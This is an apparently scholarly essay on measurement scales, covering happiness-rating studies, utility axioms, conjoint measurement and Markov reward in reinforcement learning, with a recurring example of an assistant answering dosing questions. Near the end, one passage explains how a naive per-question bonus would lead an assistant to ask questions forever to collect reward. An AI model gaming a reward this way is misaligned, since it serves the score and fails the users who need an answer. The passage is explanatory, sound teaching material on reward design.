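A cut-off requires only a ranking if the developer defines it by comparison with an option, as in "never send a reply that is worse than a refusal". A rule such as "never send a reply that scores below 50" also depends on the scores themselves. With scores of 0, 60, 90 and 100, it permits refusals (option C), which score 60. If C scored 40 instead, the rule would forbid refusals, even though the ranking would be the same. The number 50 therefore needs a meaning of its own, which anchors can provide.

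Suppose we add scores across users. One user scores A at 100 and C at 60, and another scores A at 50 and C at 60, so the totals are 150 for A and 120 for C. Multiplying the second user's scores by ten is admissible if we consider that user alone, but it changes the totals to 600 and 660, which puts C ahead. Neither user's own judgements rule this out, so we need some further way to compare people before adding their scores. If the options also affect different numbers of people, the choice of zero matters too, because adding 10 points to everyone's score raises the total more for the option with more people in it.

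### Happiness ratings

Economists and psychologists have averaged people's happiness ratings for decades, usually without establishing that the ratings form an interval scale. Bond and Lang (2019), in *The sad truth about happiness scales*, argue that such ratings almost never show which of two groups is happier on average. For example, a survey with the answers "very happy", "pretty happy" and "not too happy" divides happiness into three bands, but researchers don't know how wide the bands are or how people are spread within them.

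Researchers often assume that happiness has a normal (bell-shaped) distribution in each group, and use the answers to estimate each group's mean and spread. Even under this assumption, if one group is more varied, it has a larger share of people at both extremes, so neither group dominates the other and some rescoring reverses the order of the means.

Suppose that happiness is normally distributed in two towns, with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1 in the first, and a mean of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 1.2 in the second. The first town is happier on average. Replacing each person's happiness h with eʰ keeps everyone in the same order, but it changes the means. If h has mean m and standard deviation s, the mean of eʰ is e to the power m + s²/2. The first town's mean becomes e¹·⁵, or about 4.48, and the second's becomes e¹·⁵², or about 4.57, so the second town is now happier on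 average.

If h has a normal distribution, eʰ has a log-normal one. Bond and Lang found that the choice between the two determines whether men have become happier relative to women, and whether there is an Easterlin paradox, in which richer people are happier than poorer ones at any given time but people do not become happier as they grow richer over the years. As Chen and colleagues recount, Bond and Lang re-examined nine of the best-known findings about happiness and could reverse all of them.

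Chen and colleagues point out that the mean and the median of a normal distribution are the same, so the nine findings still hold if we read them as claims about medians. That is useful for judging whether the typical person in one group is happier than the typical person in another. It doesn't help a government that wants to know whether large gains for a few people outweigh small losses for many, because the answer depends on the sizes of the gains and losses.

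### The case for even spacing

*A Happy Probability About Happiness (and Other) Scales* (Plant, 2024) defends treating ratings from 0 to 10 as evenly spaced. Respondents who want to be understood must guess how the researchers will interpret a 7, because they cannot ask. Plant compares this to a puzzle by the economist Thomas Schelling, in which two strangers must meet in New York without agreeing on a time or place. In Schelling's class, the most common choice was noon at the information booth in Grand Central Station. Plant thinks the obvious choice for a rating scale is to put the ends at the realistic limits of happiness and use equal steps between them, because people know equal steps from height and weight. A respondent who used a curved scale could not expect anyone to guess which curve.

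This argument shows what a cooperative respondent would aim for, but Plant accepts that it doesn't prove people actually aim for that. Someone might also aim for equal steps and misjudge them.

Plant therefore reviews evidence on whether people treat the points on a scale as evenly spaced. Andrew Oswald asked people to mark their own height on a line from "very short" to "very tall", and found that the marks rose almost in a straight line with measured height. Bernard van Praag asked people to place six labels, from "very bad" to "very good", on a scale from 1 to 1,000, and found that people spaced the labels roughly evenly. Alan Krueger and David Schkade asked people about their feelings twice, a week apart, and found that high and low ratings changed by about the same amount. If the top few points covered a vast range of happiness, the happiest people's ratings should have changed less.

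The height study is the most convincing of these because a ruler provides an independent check, but people may not use a happiness scale the way they use a height scale. The third result is weaker because it supports even spacing only if the moods of happy and unhappy people vary by the same amount, which seems hard to check without an evenly spaced scale.

Plant also argues that uncertainty about the gaps is no reason to stop treating them as equal. This is partly right, because an average is a weighted sum of gaps. An analyst with no reason to think any gap is larger than the others should therefore expect the difference between two groups to be what equal gaps would give. But the true difference in a particular survey could be far from this expectation, and the reasoning doesn't extend to the ratio of two effects, which is not a weighted sum of gaps.

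Plant's main reply to Bond and Lang is that they show what would follow if people used the scale very unevenly, but give no evidence that people do. That seems right. A possible reversal should worry us more if slight unevenness could cause it than if only extreme unevenness could, so it helps to know how unevenly people use the scale and how unevenly they would have to use it to cause the reversal.

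### Measuring the unevenness

*Measuring the Unmeasurable?* (Kaiser and Lepinteur, 2026) addresses both questions with a single index, C. It is the standard deviation of the gaps between neighbouring scores, divided by the largest standard deviation possible for that number of categories. C is 0 when the gaps are equal and 1 when a single gap takes up the whole range. For the four replies, the scores 1, 3, 3.5 and 4 have a C of 0.5. The assistant that always refuses can overtake the one that gives A or D only if C is above 0.25.

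Kaiser and Lepinteur surveyed 1,127 adults in the United States and the United Kingdom in April 2026 to find out how people use a scale. Respondents rated their satisfaction with life from 0 to 10. They then saw a line with a slider for each number, with the two ends fixed, and moved the sliders to show how far apart the numbers had been in their minds when they answered. The sliders started in random positions so that their layout would not influence the answers. Respondents also had to copy an uneven layout to show that they understood the task.

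Among respondents who passed the checks, the average C was 0.174, after correcting for those who moved the sliders too little and those who said they had meant the steps to be equal. About 36% said they had meant equal steps, roughly another third had a C below 0.2, and very few had a C above 0.5. Most estimates from other methods, including a version of Oswald's height question, were between 0.12 and 0.17.

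Kaiser and Lepinteur call this mild unevenness, and they reject the hypothesis that the steps are perfectly equal. Sliders left in their random starting positions would have had an average C of about 0.3, so the respondents' scales were much more even than chance but still noticeably uneven. The distortion in a group average may be smaller than 0.174 suggests, because people's scales were uneven in different ways that would partly cancel out.

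### Rescoring published results

Kaiser and Lepinteur then examined over 40,000 estimates from more than 80 economics papers. Seventy-three of the papers were about wellbeing, and the rest used similar scales for trust, attitudes to risk, political views and other matters. Most of the estimates were regression coefficients, which show how much ratings differ with a factor such as unemployment when other recorded characteristics are the same.

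A regression coefficient has a similar formula to the average. A researcher can cut the scale at each point and estimate how unemployment affects the chance of a rating above the cut. The overall coefficient is the sum of these effects, each multiplied by the gap between the scores on either side of the cut. If unemployment lowers the chance at every cut, its coefficient is negative under any rescoring that gives higher ratings higher scores. If the effects have different signs at different cuts, some such rescoring reverses the sign of the coefficient, and Kaiser and Lepinteur calculated the one with the least uneven gaps.

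About 60% of the wellbeing estimates change sign under some rescoring. With C limited to the range they consider plausible on average, 0.15 to 0.20, the share falls to about 25%. Most of these estimates are for background variables that the papers never printed. Among the estimates that the papers' conclusions rest on, hardly any that were statistically significant at the 5% level change sign within the plausible range. (An estimate is significant at this level if chance alone would produce one at least as large less than 5% of the time.)

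Most significant estimates also stay significant, but this depends heavily on how strong the original evidence was. Within the plausible range, 15% of the significant estimates can lose significance, including about 85% of those with p-values between 0.01 and 0.05. About 95% of estimates with p-values below 0.001 stay significant at the 5% level under any increasing rescoring.

The relative sizes of effects are much less certain. Across the studies that include both unemployment and household income, the average ratio of the unemployment effect to the log-income effect varies from about −2 to −5 within the plausible range. Unemployment and income can affect different parts of the scale, so stretching one part may change one effect more than the other.

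The assumed spacing between scores can greatly change the estimate of how much money would compensate for unemployment. In American survey data on more than 1.2 million people, the ratio is −1.647 with equal steps. To offset the lower rating that goes with unemployment, the logarithm of a person's income would have to rise by 1.647, which means adding about 4.19 times their original income. At the median income of $54,000, that is about $226,000 a year. With C up to 0.2, the figure could be anywhere from $186,000 to $312,000. No increasing rescoring could make unemployment appear good for people in these data.

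These results support Plant on the direction of effects when the evidence for an effect was strong to begin with, but not his broader claim that plausible departures from even spacing would change few, if any, conclusions. The amount of money estimated to make up for unemployment could change by more than $100,000 a year.

They also don't support averaging ranks, because the survey respondents chose their own numbers on a scale with ten visible steps. If a pharmacist only puts four replies in order and a developer numbers them 1 to 4, nobody has judged the gaps between them. When the pharmacist scored the replies herself, at 0, 60, 90 and 100, the gaps were far from equal, with a C of about 0.44.

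### Assuming a quantity and measuring one

The slider task shows how people space the numbers, but it assumes that satisfaction comes in amounts. The psychologist Joel Michell has long objected to this kind of assumption. He argues that measuring something means finding how many units of it there are, so only attributes with a quantitative structure can be measured. Whether satisfaction has such a structure is an empirical question, and he thinks psychologists have mostly assumed the answer instead of testing it.

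Mass shows what a test could look like. Narens and Luce trace the theory to the physicist Hermann von Helmholtz, who in 1887 set out conditions under which objects on a pan balance behave like numbers under addition. For example, if object A outweighs B, and C outweighs D, then A and C together must outweigh B and D together. Anyone can check this with a balance. If all the conditions hold, we can assign masses so that the mass of two objects together is the sum of their individual masses, and we only have to choose the unit. The fact that mass has a ratio scale is therefore a discovery about mass.

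Nobody knows how to add two feelings together the way we add weights on a balance, and two clear replies in a row do not make one reply that is twice as clear. In 1940, most members of a committee of the British Association for the Advancement of Science concluded that fundamental measurement in psychology was impossible because there was no such way of combining things. Stevens, whose work on loudness the committee had examined, responded by defining measurement more broadly, as assigning numbers to things according to a rule. Michell objects that this definition lets psychologists skip testing whether the thing they are scoring is quantitative.

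The same objection applies to Plant, who writes that happiness is a quantity if people can be more or less happy. "More or less" establishes only an order. A major outranks a captain, who outranks a lieutenant, but there is no amount of rank between them. Someone given a slider for each rank could still space the three evenly, and a survey might find that most people did.

Stevens's defenders can reply that there is nothing further to test. The physicist Percy Bridgman held that a scientific concept means no more than the operations scientists use to apply it, a view known as operationalism. On this view, having a life satisfaction of 7 is just answering 7 to the standard question, and the scores are good if they are useful. They do seem useful. Kaiser and Lepinteur cite a study in which people's satisfaction with their jobs, homes and health predicted whether they would later leave or make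 a change, and the relation was nearly linear.

This is a reasonable defence of ratings as predictors. It is less successful for value functions, because the pharmacist who scores a wrong dose far below a refusal means to describe the replies, not just the numbers she would write down. Operationalism also makes it hard to explain how one survey question could measure happiness better than another, since each question would define its own concept. Michell's objection is therefore serious for claims about distances and ratios, but it does not affect claims about order.

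Researchers can also answer the objection by testing. Narens and Luce describe a scale type as a theoretical claim, which a researcher can state precisely only with an explicit model of how people produce the numbers. They criticise Stevens for assuming, on intuition alone, that people's direct estimates of loudness formed a ratio scale. But they also reject the committee's conclusion, because theorists in the 1960s found conditions for interval scales that require comparing options that differ in two or more respects, but not combining objects.

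### Measures of AI systems

*Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (Perrier, 2025) proposes applying the same theory to AI systems. Researchers would start with a relation such as "is at least as capable as", check whether it is transitive and consistent across repeated tests, and only then decide what kind of scale represents it. Perrier classifies leaderboard rank as an ordinal scale and measures such as training time and energy use as ratio scales. Perrier's example of an interval scale is a hypothetical capability score from item response theory, a family of statistical models that estimate a test-taker's ability and each question's difficulty from right and wrong answers.

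The proposal is an outline, and Perrier acknowledges several obstacles. If one system is better than another at some tasks and worse at others, no single scale of capability represents them. A system may also change while researchers are measuring it, or do well in one setting and badly in another.

Michell's objection also applies to the item response score, because an item response model usually assumes that ability is a quantity and then estimates how much of it each system has. A good fit to the test results is some evidence for this assumption, but a different model with a curved ability scale could fit equally well.

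The classification also depends on what a number is supposed to represent. One model can have twice as many parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) as another, but this doesn't make it twice as capable. Likewise, if one system's score on a test rises from 40% to 60% and another's rises from 60% to 80%, both have gained the same number of correct answers. They may not have gained the same amount of capability, because the questions a system still gets wrong at 60% may be much harder.

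## What fixes the distances between scores

A pharmacist's ranking of the four replies doesn't determine the gaps between their scores, so an analyst who wants an interval scale needs more information from her. Her choices between gambles, trade-offs between attributes, or direct comparisons of the differences between replies can fix the gaps. Researchers also infer gaps from how often people choose one option over another, but this requires a statistical model of choice. Each method has its own axioms, and different methods can give the same reply different scores.

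### Gambles

In the 1940s, the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved that a person's preferences between gambles determine an interval scale if they satisfy four conditions. The first two are completeness and transitivity, applied to gambles as well as guaranteed results. The third, continuity, requires that if she prefers A to C and C to D, there is some probability p at which she is indifferent between getting C for certain and a gamble that gives A with probability p and D otherwise. The fourth, independence, requires that if she prefers one gamble to another, she still prefers it when both have the same chance of being replaced by the same third thing. If she is indifferent between the two gambles, she must remain indifferent after this change.

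Anyone who meets these conditions has a utility function u whose expected value ranks all gambles in the same order she does. We can choose only the zero and unit of u freely.

The proof also provides a way to measure u, called the standard gamble. The analyst sets u(D) to 0 and u(A) to 1, offers a person a choice between C for certain and a gamble between A and D, and varies the chance of A until she is indifferent. If she is indifferent at a 60% chance of A, u(C) is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6. If her answer for B is 90%, u(B) is 0.9.

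Independence lets the analyst use these numbers for other gambles. Suppose an assistant will give B or C with equal probability. The person is indifferent between B and a 90% chance of A, and between C and a 60% chance of A, so she can swap each reply for its equivalent gamble. She then has a 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 75% chance of A, and gets D otherwise. Every gamble among the four replies reduces in this way to a single chance of A, which is the gamble's expected utility.

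Continuity can fail if the worst outcome is bad enough. Suppose a pharmacist would accept no risk of a fatal dose, however small, just to make a correct reply clearer. The pharmacist's ranking is lexical, and real numbers often cannot represent such rankings. But most people accept very small risks of death for minor benefits, for example when they cross a road to buy a newspaper. Independence is more controversial than continuity.

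### The Allais pattern

The economist Maurice Allais described the best-known violation of independence in 1953. His example involves two choices, which we can set out (in dollars) as lotteries with 100 numbered tickets:

| Option | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First choice, safe | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| First choice, risky | nothing | $5 million | $1 million |
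| Second choice, smaller prize | $1 million | $1 million | nothing |
| Second choice, larger prize | nothing | $5 million | nothing |

Many people take the safe option in the first choice and the larger prize in the second, but no utilities fit both answers. Within each choice, tickets 12–100 pay the same either way, so taking the safe option in the first implies that 0.11 × u($1 million) is greater than 0.10 × u($5 million) + 0.01 × u(nothing), and taking the larger prize in the second implies the reverse.

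The usual reply is that the axioms are normative, meaning they describe how people should choose, not how they do. The statistician Leonard Savage, who developed his own axioms for expected utility, gave the common answers when he first saw the problem. After rewriting it as a table of tickets, he decided his second answer had been a mistake and changed it.

Someone might instead defend the common answers by saying that getting nothing after turning down a certain million is worse than getting nothing after a long shot. If these are different outcomes, there is no violation. But this defence creates a problem for the standard gamble, where a person gets D only after turning down something certain. The D that the analyst sets at 0 would then not be the same as an ordinary wrong dose.

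The normative reply may be a good defence of expected utility as a guide to choice, but it is less helpful for measuring someone's utilities, because the person answering may not follow the axioms. Suppose she is indifferent between C for certain and a 60% chance of A, with D otherwise. If we cut both chances to a quarter of their size, independence implies that she is indifferent between a 25% chance of C and a 15% chance of A. People who are especially attracted to certainty often prefer the better prize once neither option is certain, so she might need only a 12% chance of A. Her first answer puts C at 0.6, and her second puts it at 0.12 ÷ 0.25 = 0.48. The axioms imply that at least one of these answers is wrong, but the analyst can't use them to work out which.

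### Trade-offs

Trade-offs can fix distances without any gambles. Bouyssou and Pirlot describe a consultant choosing an office. One office is 20 minutes from his home, and 70% of his clients live near it. If the journey took 25 minutes, he would need 78% of his clients nearby to like the office just as much. If 78% already lived nearby, he would need 88% to make up for the same five extra minutes. Both increases make up for the same five minutes, so they are worth the same to him, and we can score 70%, 78% and 88% as 0, 1 and 2.

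The analyst uses the five minutes as a fixed unit to mark off successive steps of equal value along the other attribute. Debreu published a theory of this method in 1960, and the psychologist Duncan Luce and the statistician John Tukey published a more general one in 1964, which they called conjoint measurement. Conjoint measurement was an answer to the British Association committee, and *Fundamental Measurement* credits Luce and Tukey with seeing that fundamental measurement is a theoretical property, not a physical operation.

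In the additive version, each attribute gets its own scores, and the sums of these scores rank the options. This is possible only for some rankings. Suppose a pharmacist ranks nine replies from 1 (best) to 9 (worst), in an order that Bouyssou and Pirlot constructed to show how additivity can fail:

| | Clear | Clumsy | Muddled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact dose | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Range of doses | 2 | 5 | 8 |
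| General advice | 6 | 7 | 9 |

At every level of clarity, she prefers an exact dose to a range and a range to general advice. At every level of accuracy, she prefers clear to clumsy and clumsy to muddled. So far, her preferences meet the requirements for additive scores.

But she ranks a clear range (2) above a clumsy exact dose (3), so going from clumsy to clear must add more to the score than going from a range to an exact dose. She also ranks clumsy general advice (7) above a muddled range (8), so going from muddled to clumsy must add more than going from general advice to a range. Together, these imply that going from muddled to clear adds more than going from general advice to an exact dose, so clear general advice should beat a muddled exact dose. But she ranks clear general advice sixth and a muddled exact dose fourth, so no additive scores can produce her ranking.

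She violates a condition called double cancellation. For accuracy levels a, b, c and clarity levels x, y, z, if (b, x) is at least as good as (a, y), and (c, y) is at least as good as (b, z), then (c, x) must be at least as good as (a, z). The name comes from the fact that b and y each appear on both sides when we add the two comparisons, so they cancel.

If she moves clear general advice up to fourth place, the conflict disappears. Accuracy scores of 6, 2 and 0 and clarity scores of 8, 3 and 0 reproduce her ranking, but so do accuracy scores of 22, 10 and 0 and clarity scores of 24, 11 and 0. The accuracy score for a range is a third of the way from general advice to an exact dose in the first set, and 45% of the way in the second. A ranking of a few options can therefore pass every test of additivity without fixing the distances between scores.

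To fix the distances exactly, the analyst needs attributes that vary finely enough for exact matches, like the consultant's travel time. It must also be possible to add up enough smaller steps to cover any larger one. Under these conditions, the scores for the two attributes are interval scales with a common unit. The analyst can choose each scale's zero separately, but can change the unit only for both at once.

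Bouyssou and Pirlot warn against asking people which attribute is "more important". On the first set of scores, clarity spans 8 points and accuracy 6, but only because the least accurate reply in the table is harmless general advice. We could not simply add a wrong dose as a fourth row. A wrong dose is more dangerous when it is stated clearly, so the preference for clear replies would reverse in that row.

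The method is also demanding in practice. People must find exact matches between options that may be hypothetical, and an error in the first match affects all the later ones. Bouyssou and Pirlot report that decision analysts seldom use it.

### Judged differences

An analyst can also ask directly whether the step from D to C is at least as big as the step from B to A. The aim is to find scores for which V(C) − V(D) ≥ V(A) − V(B) exactly when the answer is yes, and likewise for every other pair of steps.

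In 1971, Luce, Tversky, David Krantz and Patrick Suppes set out axioms under which such scores exist and form an interval scale. The judge must be able to compare any two steps, and her comparisons must be transitive. Reversing two steps must reverse their order, so if going from D to C is the bigger improvement, going from C to D is the bigger loss. Steps must also add up, so if each half of one journey is at least as big as the matching half of another, the whole first journey must be at least as big as the whole second one. Finally, as with trade-offs, exact matches must exist, and no step can be infinitely larger than another.

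Suppose D scores 0 and A scores 100. If the pharmacist judges the step from D to C to be bigger than the step from C to A, then C scores more than 50. The analyst can find a reply that the pharmacist considers halfway between D and A and score it 50, then find one halfway between that reply and A and score it 75, and so on. Each time the pharmacist compares C with a new midpoint, the range of possible scores for C halves. Five comparisons narrow the range to about three points, for example from 59.4 to 62.5.

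This is much easier than matching trade-offs. One could answer the worry that no choice corresponds to such judgements by asking about money. Smith and Dyer imagine that the medical doctor is indifferent between earning $100,000 in Los Angeles and $120,000 in Ann Arbor, with the same prestige. Her preference for Los Angeles is then worth $20,000. This measures the size of the step from Ann Arbor to Los Angeles only if the amount she would pay doesn't depend on her salary and a dollar is worth the same to her at any salary. A doctor who earned more might well pay more to live in the city she liked.

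### How trade-offs and judged differences can disagree

Two sets of distances can disagree even when they come from one person with consistent preferences. Smith and Dyer give the example of someone who values a life as health times the square root of its length in years (times a factor for consumption, which we can hold fixed). Health ranges from 0.2 to 1. For a given length, the value of a life is proportional to health, so she judges a health of 0.6 to be halfway between 0.2 and 1.

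Trade-offs give a different midpoint, 0.447. She is indifferent between 50 years at health 0.2 and 10 years at health 0.447, because 0.2 × √50 and 0.447 × √10 are both about 1.41. She is also indifferent between 50 years at 0.447 and 10 years at full health, since both come to about 3.16. Each improvement in health is therefore worth 40 of her 50 years, so this method counts the two improvements as equal.

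The two methods disagree because she multiplies health by a function of length, while the trade-off method finds scores that add. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. This preserves her ranking of the lives but changes the distances between their scores. Both sets of scores correctly rank lives whose lengths and levels of health are certain, so the ranking alone can't determine which set measures how much better one life is than another.

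Smith and Dyer explain that the methods agree if the attributes are "difference independent", meaning that the size of an improvement in one attribute doesn't depend on the levels of the others. The condition fails here because she sees the same improvement in health as bigger in a longer life. Analysts commonly ask for judged midpoints on each attribute and then add up the scores, which can give the wrong ranking for her. Smith and Dyer recommend checking the condition with the client first, which seems reasonable since it takes only a few extra questions.

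### Does utility measure strength of preference?

When gambles are used, a person's attitude to risk is another possible source of disagreement. Dyer and Sarin imagine someone who is indifferent between three oranges for certain and an even chance of eight oranges or none. The gamble gives four oranges on average, so economists would usually call this person risk averse. But suppose going from none to three is as big an improvement for this person as going from three to eight. Three oranges are then halfway in value between none and eight, so the values of the outcomes are enough to explain the indifference. Dyer and Sarin call such a person "relatively risk neutral".

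If the cautious pharmacist needs a 75% chance of A before she will give up a guaranteed refusal (C), her utility for C is 0.75, but her riskless value for it is still 0.6. Dyer and Sarin attribute the extra 0.15 to her attitude to risk.

The founders of the theory did not claim that utility measures strength of preference. *Expected utility* (Quiggin, 2002) notes that von Neumann and Morgenstern denied that the cardinal nature of their utilities had any normative significance, and that Savage warned against confusing these utilities with an older notion of utility without risk. The economist Daniel Ellsberg argued for a similar separation in 1954. According to Dyer and Sarin, Ellsberg and the decision theorist Peter Fishburn rejected the link between utility and strength of preference because the axioms for strength of preference do not involve risk.

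The economist John Harsanyi defended the link, arguing that a person's preferences between gambles should depend only on how strongly she prefers one outcome to another, with no additional attitude to risk. On this view, if the pharmacist thinks C is only 0.6 of the way from D to A, she shouldn't turn down a gamble with a 70% chance of A and a 30% chance of D in favour of C. If she does, either she is making a mistake about the gamble or she values C more highly than she said.

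This is attractive if we think of caution as a bias, but the gamble axioms don't imply it. Dyer and Sarin cite a proof by Sarin that the link holds exactly when a person accepts a further condition. Suppose a coin toss will decide which of two replies a user gets. The condition is that the person's ranking of possible improvements to the heads reply must not depend on the tails reply. A cautious pharmacist might reject this. If the tails reply is safe, replacing a wrong dose on heads with a refusal removes the last chance of harm. She might consider that improvement more important than she would if tails also brought a wrong dose, and it's not obvious that this would be irrational.

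Broome's defence in *Weighing Goods* (1991) depends less on what people say about the sizes of steps. He doubts that we have a precise idea of how much better one thing is than another before we weigh differences against each other. We do this, for example, when we choose under uncertainty, weighing what we would gain if things went well against what we would lose if they went badly. If the pharmacist's utilities show how these differences count, we can reasonably take them to measure how much better one reply is than another.

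This is a strong reply to anyone who thinks judged differences are the only real ones. But people also weigh differences when there is no risk, as when they trade health against years of life, and the resulting distances need not match those from gambles. Broome's argument therefore needs a reason to prefer one kind of weighing to the others.

There is some evidence that the two measures differ in practice. *The Relationship Between Risk Attitude and Strength of Preference* reports a field study of 253 farmers, who answered questions about both in two consecutive years, and concludes that risk attitude and strength of preference are distinct. Harsanyi's claim was about how people should choose, so this finding does not refute it. Some of the difference could also come from the attraction of certainty seen in the Allais pattern rather than from a settled attitude to risk.

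Dyer and Sarin suggest separating the two when different people are responsible for them. A hospital could ask pharmacists how much better one reply is than another, and ask its managers how much risk to accept. This would be simplest if attitude to risk followed a single rule. David Bell and Howard Raiffa argued that a rational person's should, which means that for someone who is risk averse relative to her values, with V running from 0 to 1,

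u = (1 − e⁻ᵏⱽ) / (1 − e⁻ᵏ),

where a larger k means more caution. If V(C) is 0.6 and the managers' answer to a standard gamble puts u(C) at 0.75, k is about 1.36. Reply B, with V(B) = 0.9, should then have a utility of about 0.95. The hospital can test this by asking the managers for a second standard gamble, this time about B. An answer far from 95% would suggest that the rule does not describe their attitude to risk, or that they value the replies differently from the pharmacists.

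## Scoring actions and sequences of actions

A pharmacist can score four replies one at a time, but a conversation about a medicine may run to twenty turns with several possible replies at each, which makes too many possible conversations to score separately. It would be much easier to score each step and add up the scores, which is how the return is calculated in reinforcement learning. Whether the sum matches a person's judgement of the whole conversation depends on how the steps combine in that judgement.

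### When steps can be added up

In 2004, the computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed the reward hypothesis, which says that every goal or purpose amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single numerical reward. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) works out which preferences the hypothesis holds for.

We can start from preferences over histories (records of what an agent observed and did) and over gambles between histories. If these preferences meet the four expected-utility axioms, each history has a utility u. We can then define a reward by giving each step the amount by which it changes the utility of the history so far. But this reward may depend on everything that has happened, so working out the reward for the next reply in a conversation might require remembering the whole conversation. Reinforcement learning normally uses a Markov reward,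 which depends only on the latest step.

A Markov reward requires a fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference. Suppose we put the same step t in front of two histories, X and Y. The axiom requires the gap between them to change by a factor γ(t), between 0 and 1, that does not depend on what X and Y are:

u(t, X) − u(t, Y) = γ(t) · [u(X) − u(Y)].

Rearranging this shows that u(t, X) − γ(t) · u(X) is the same for every X. If we call this quantity r(t), the reward for the step, then

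u(t, X) = r(t) + γ(t) · u(X).

If we apply the formula again to X, and keep going in the same way, the utility of a long history becomes a discounted sum of rewards. Bowling and colleagues prove that a Markov reward exists exactly when all five axioms hold. The empty history must have a utility of 0, so we can choose only the unit, and the rewards therefore form a ratio scale.

One can also state the fifth axiom without mentioning utilities. If γ(t) is 1 and a coin toss will decide between X and Y, the person must be indifferent between t coming before X and t coming before Y, even if she much prefers X to Y and t would delay X.

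In *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022) had already proved a similar result with a more intuitive axiom, memorylessness. It requires a person to rank continuations in the same order whatever came before. The utility of a history then has the same form, but the multiplier can be any positive number. Suppose a pharmacist thinks that asking a parent to weigh a child makes the next reply matter more. Without the question, she scores a clear reply at 100, a refusal at 60 and a wrong dose at 0. After the question, she scores them at 90, 30 and −60, so the gaps between the scores are 1.5 times as large. These preferences are memoryless, with a reward of −60 for the question and a multiplier of 1.5, but Bowling and colleagues' version excludes them because it limits γ to at most 1. If it allowed larger values, the two versions would agree.

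A stronger axiom, additivity, makes every multiplier 1, so the score of a sequence is the sum of its rewards. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh also consider people who care only about where a course of action begins and ends. The score is then Φ(end) − Φ(start), where Φ is a function of states. This suits chess, where only the final result counts, but not gymnastics, where judges score the whole routine.

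### A task that no Markov reward fits

Some sensible instructions violate the fifth axiom. Suppose a parent asks for a child's dose in the morning and again in the evening, and the assistant can answer in milligrams or millilitres. Either unit is fine, but switching between them could confuse the parent. The parent asks the evening question whatever the assistant did in the morning, and the state records only which question the assistant is answering.

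Let the rewards be m₁ and l₁ for milligrams and millilitres in the morning, and m₂ and l₂ in the evening. The returns of the four policies are:

| | Milligrams in the evening | Millilitres in the evening |
|---|---|---|
| Milligrams in the morning | m₁ + γm₂ | m₁ + γl₂ |
| Millilitres in the morning | l₁ + γm₂ | l₁ + γl₂ |

The returns of the two consistent policies, which keep to one unit, add up to m₁ + l₁ + γ(m₂ + l₂). The returns of the two inconsistent policies, which switch units, add up to the same total. No choice of rewards can therefore give both consistent policies higher returns than both inconsistent ones, because their total would then be higher too.

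Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, give a two-state example in which the acceptable policies are the two that take different actions in the two states. By the same sums, no Markov reward makes exactly those two policies best. They also mention an agent on a grid that must always move in the same direction. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) shows that a set of policies can be exactly the best ones under some Markov reward if and only if the permitted actions can be listed separately for each state, with every combination of them acceptable.

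This condition also means that no Markov reward makes playing rock, paper and scissors with equal probability the only optimal policy. *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (2026) allows a preference for randomising by applying the independence axiom only to chance in the environment, not to the agent's own random choices.

A designer can easily reward a single policy that never randomises, by giving 1 for the action it takes in each state and −1 for any other. Finding a reward for a set of acceptable policies is harder. Abel and colleagues generated random sets in small environments, typically with four states and three actions, and in nearly every setting some of the sets had no suitable reward. Fewer sets had one when the acceptable policies differed more from each other. Abel and colleagues also give efficient algorithms that either construct a suitable reward or show that none exists,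 so a designer can check in advance. Even if a task has a suitable reward in each of two environments, there may be no single reward that works in both.

The usual fix is to record the relevant past events in the state. If the evening state includes the unit that the assistant used in the morning, a reward of 1 for using that unit again is enough. This adds little to the state for one unit of measurement, but a goal that depends on many past events may need a very large state.

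Another repair is to use more than one reward. Miura (2023) proves in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* that rewards with several dimensions can characterise every set of deterministic policies, apart from degenerate cases. In the dosing example without discounting, one reward could give 1 for milligrams in the morning and −1 for milligrams in the evening, and a second could do the opposite. The consistent policies are exactly those with no negative total on either reward. However, a pair of totals is not a single score, and Bowling and colleagues point out that the extra expressive power requires violating at least one axiom.

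### Changing the reward but not the best action

Different rewards can also lead to the same behaviour. Choose any function Φ of states that is 0 once the task has ended, and add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each step from a state s to a state s′. This is potential-based shaping, which Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell introduced in 1999. Over a whole course of action, the additions to the return are

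[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

Every term except −Φ(s₀) cancels with a term in the next bracket or disappears at the end, so the new score of an action is Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φ(s). Every action in the same state loses the same amount, so the order of the actions and the gaps between their scores don't change. The scores of different states lose different amounts, so their order may change.

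In the earlier example with γ = 0.9, the assistant could refuse for a reward of 60, or ask for the patient's weight for 0 and then give a clear reply for 100. Let Φ be 50 when the weight is unknown and 80 when it is known. The reward for asking becomes 0 + 0.9 × 80 − 50 = 22, and the other figures change as follows:

| | Original | Shaped |
|---|---|---|
| Next reward for asking | 0 | 22 |
| Next reward for refusing | 60 | 10 |
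| Return from asking, then replying | 90 | 40 |
| Return from refusing | 60 | 10 |
| Value of the state "weight unknown" | 90 | 40 |
| Value of the state "weight known" | 100 | 20 |

Asking still scores 30 points more than refusing. Designers use shaping because it can make learning faster, and in this example even an agent that looked only at the next reward would now ask. But shaping has also reversed the order of the two states' values, although knowing the weight is no worse than before. If a reward represents only which actions are better in each state, shaping is an admissible transformation, and comparing the values of two states is meaningless.

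Adding a bonus of 50 for each question would be unsafe, because an assistant would earn more by asking questions forever (50/(1 − 0.9) = 500) than by asking once and then replying (50 + 90 = 140). Shaping avoids this because asking again when the weight is already known loses 80 − 0.9 × 80 = 8 points. Abel and Ho give the example of a runner who rewards herself for beating yesterday's time. Unless she also penalises slower runs, she earns the most reward by repeatedly slowing down and improving again.

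### What data reveal about a reward

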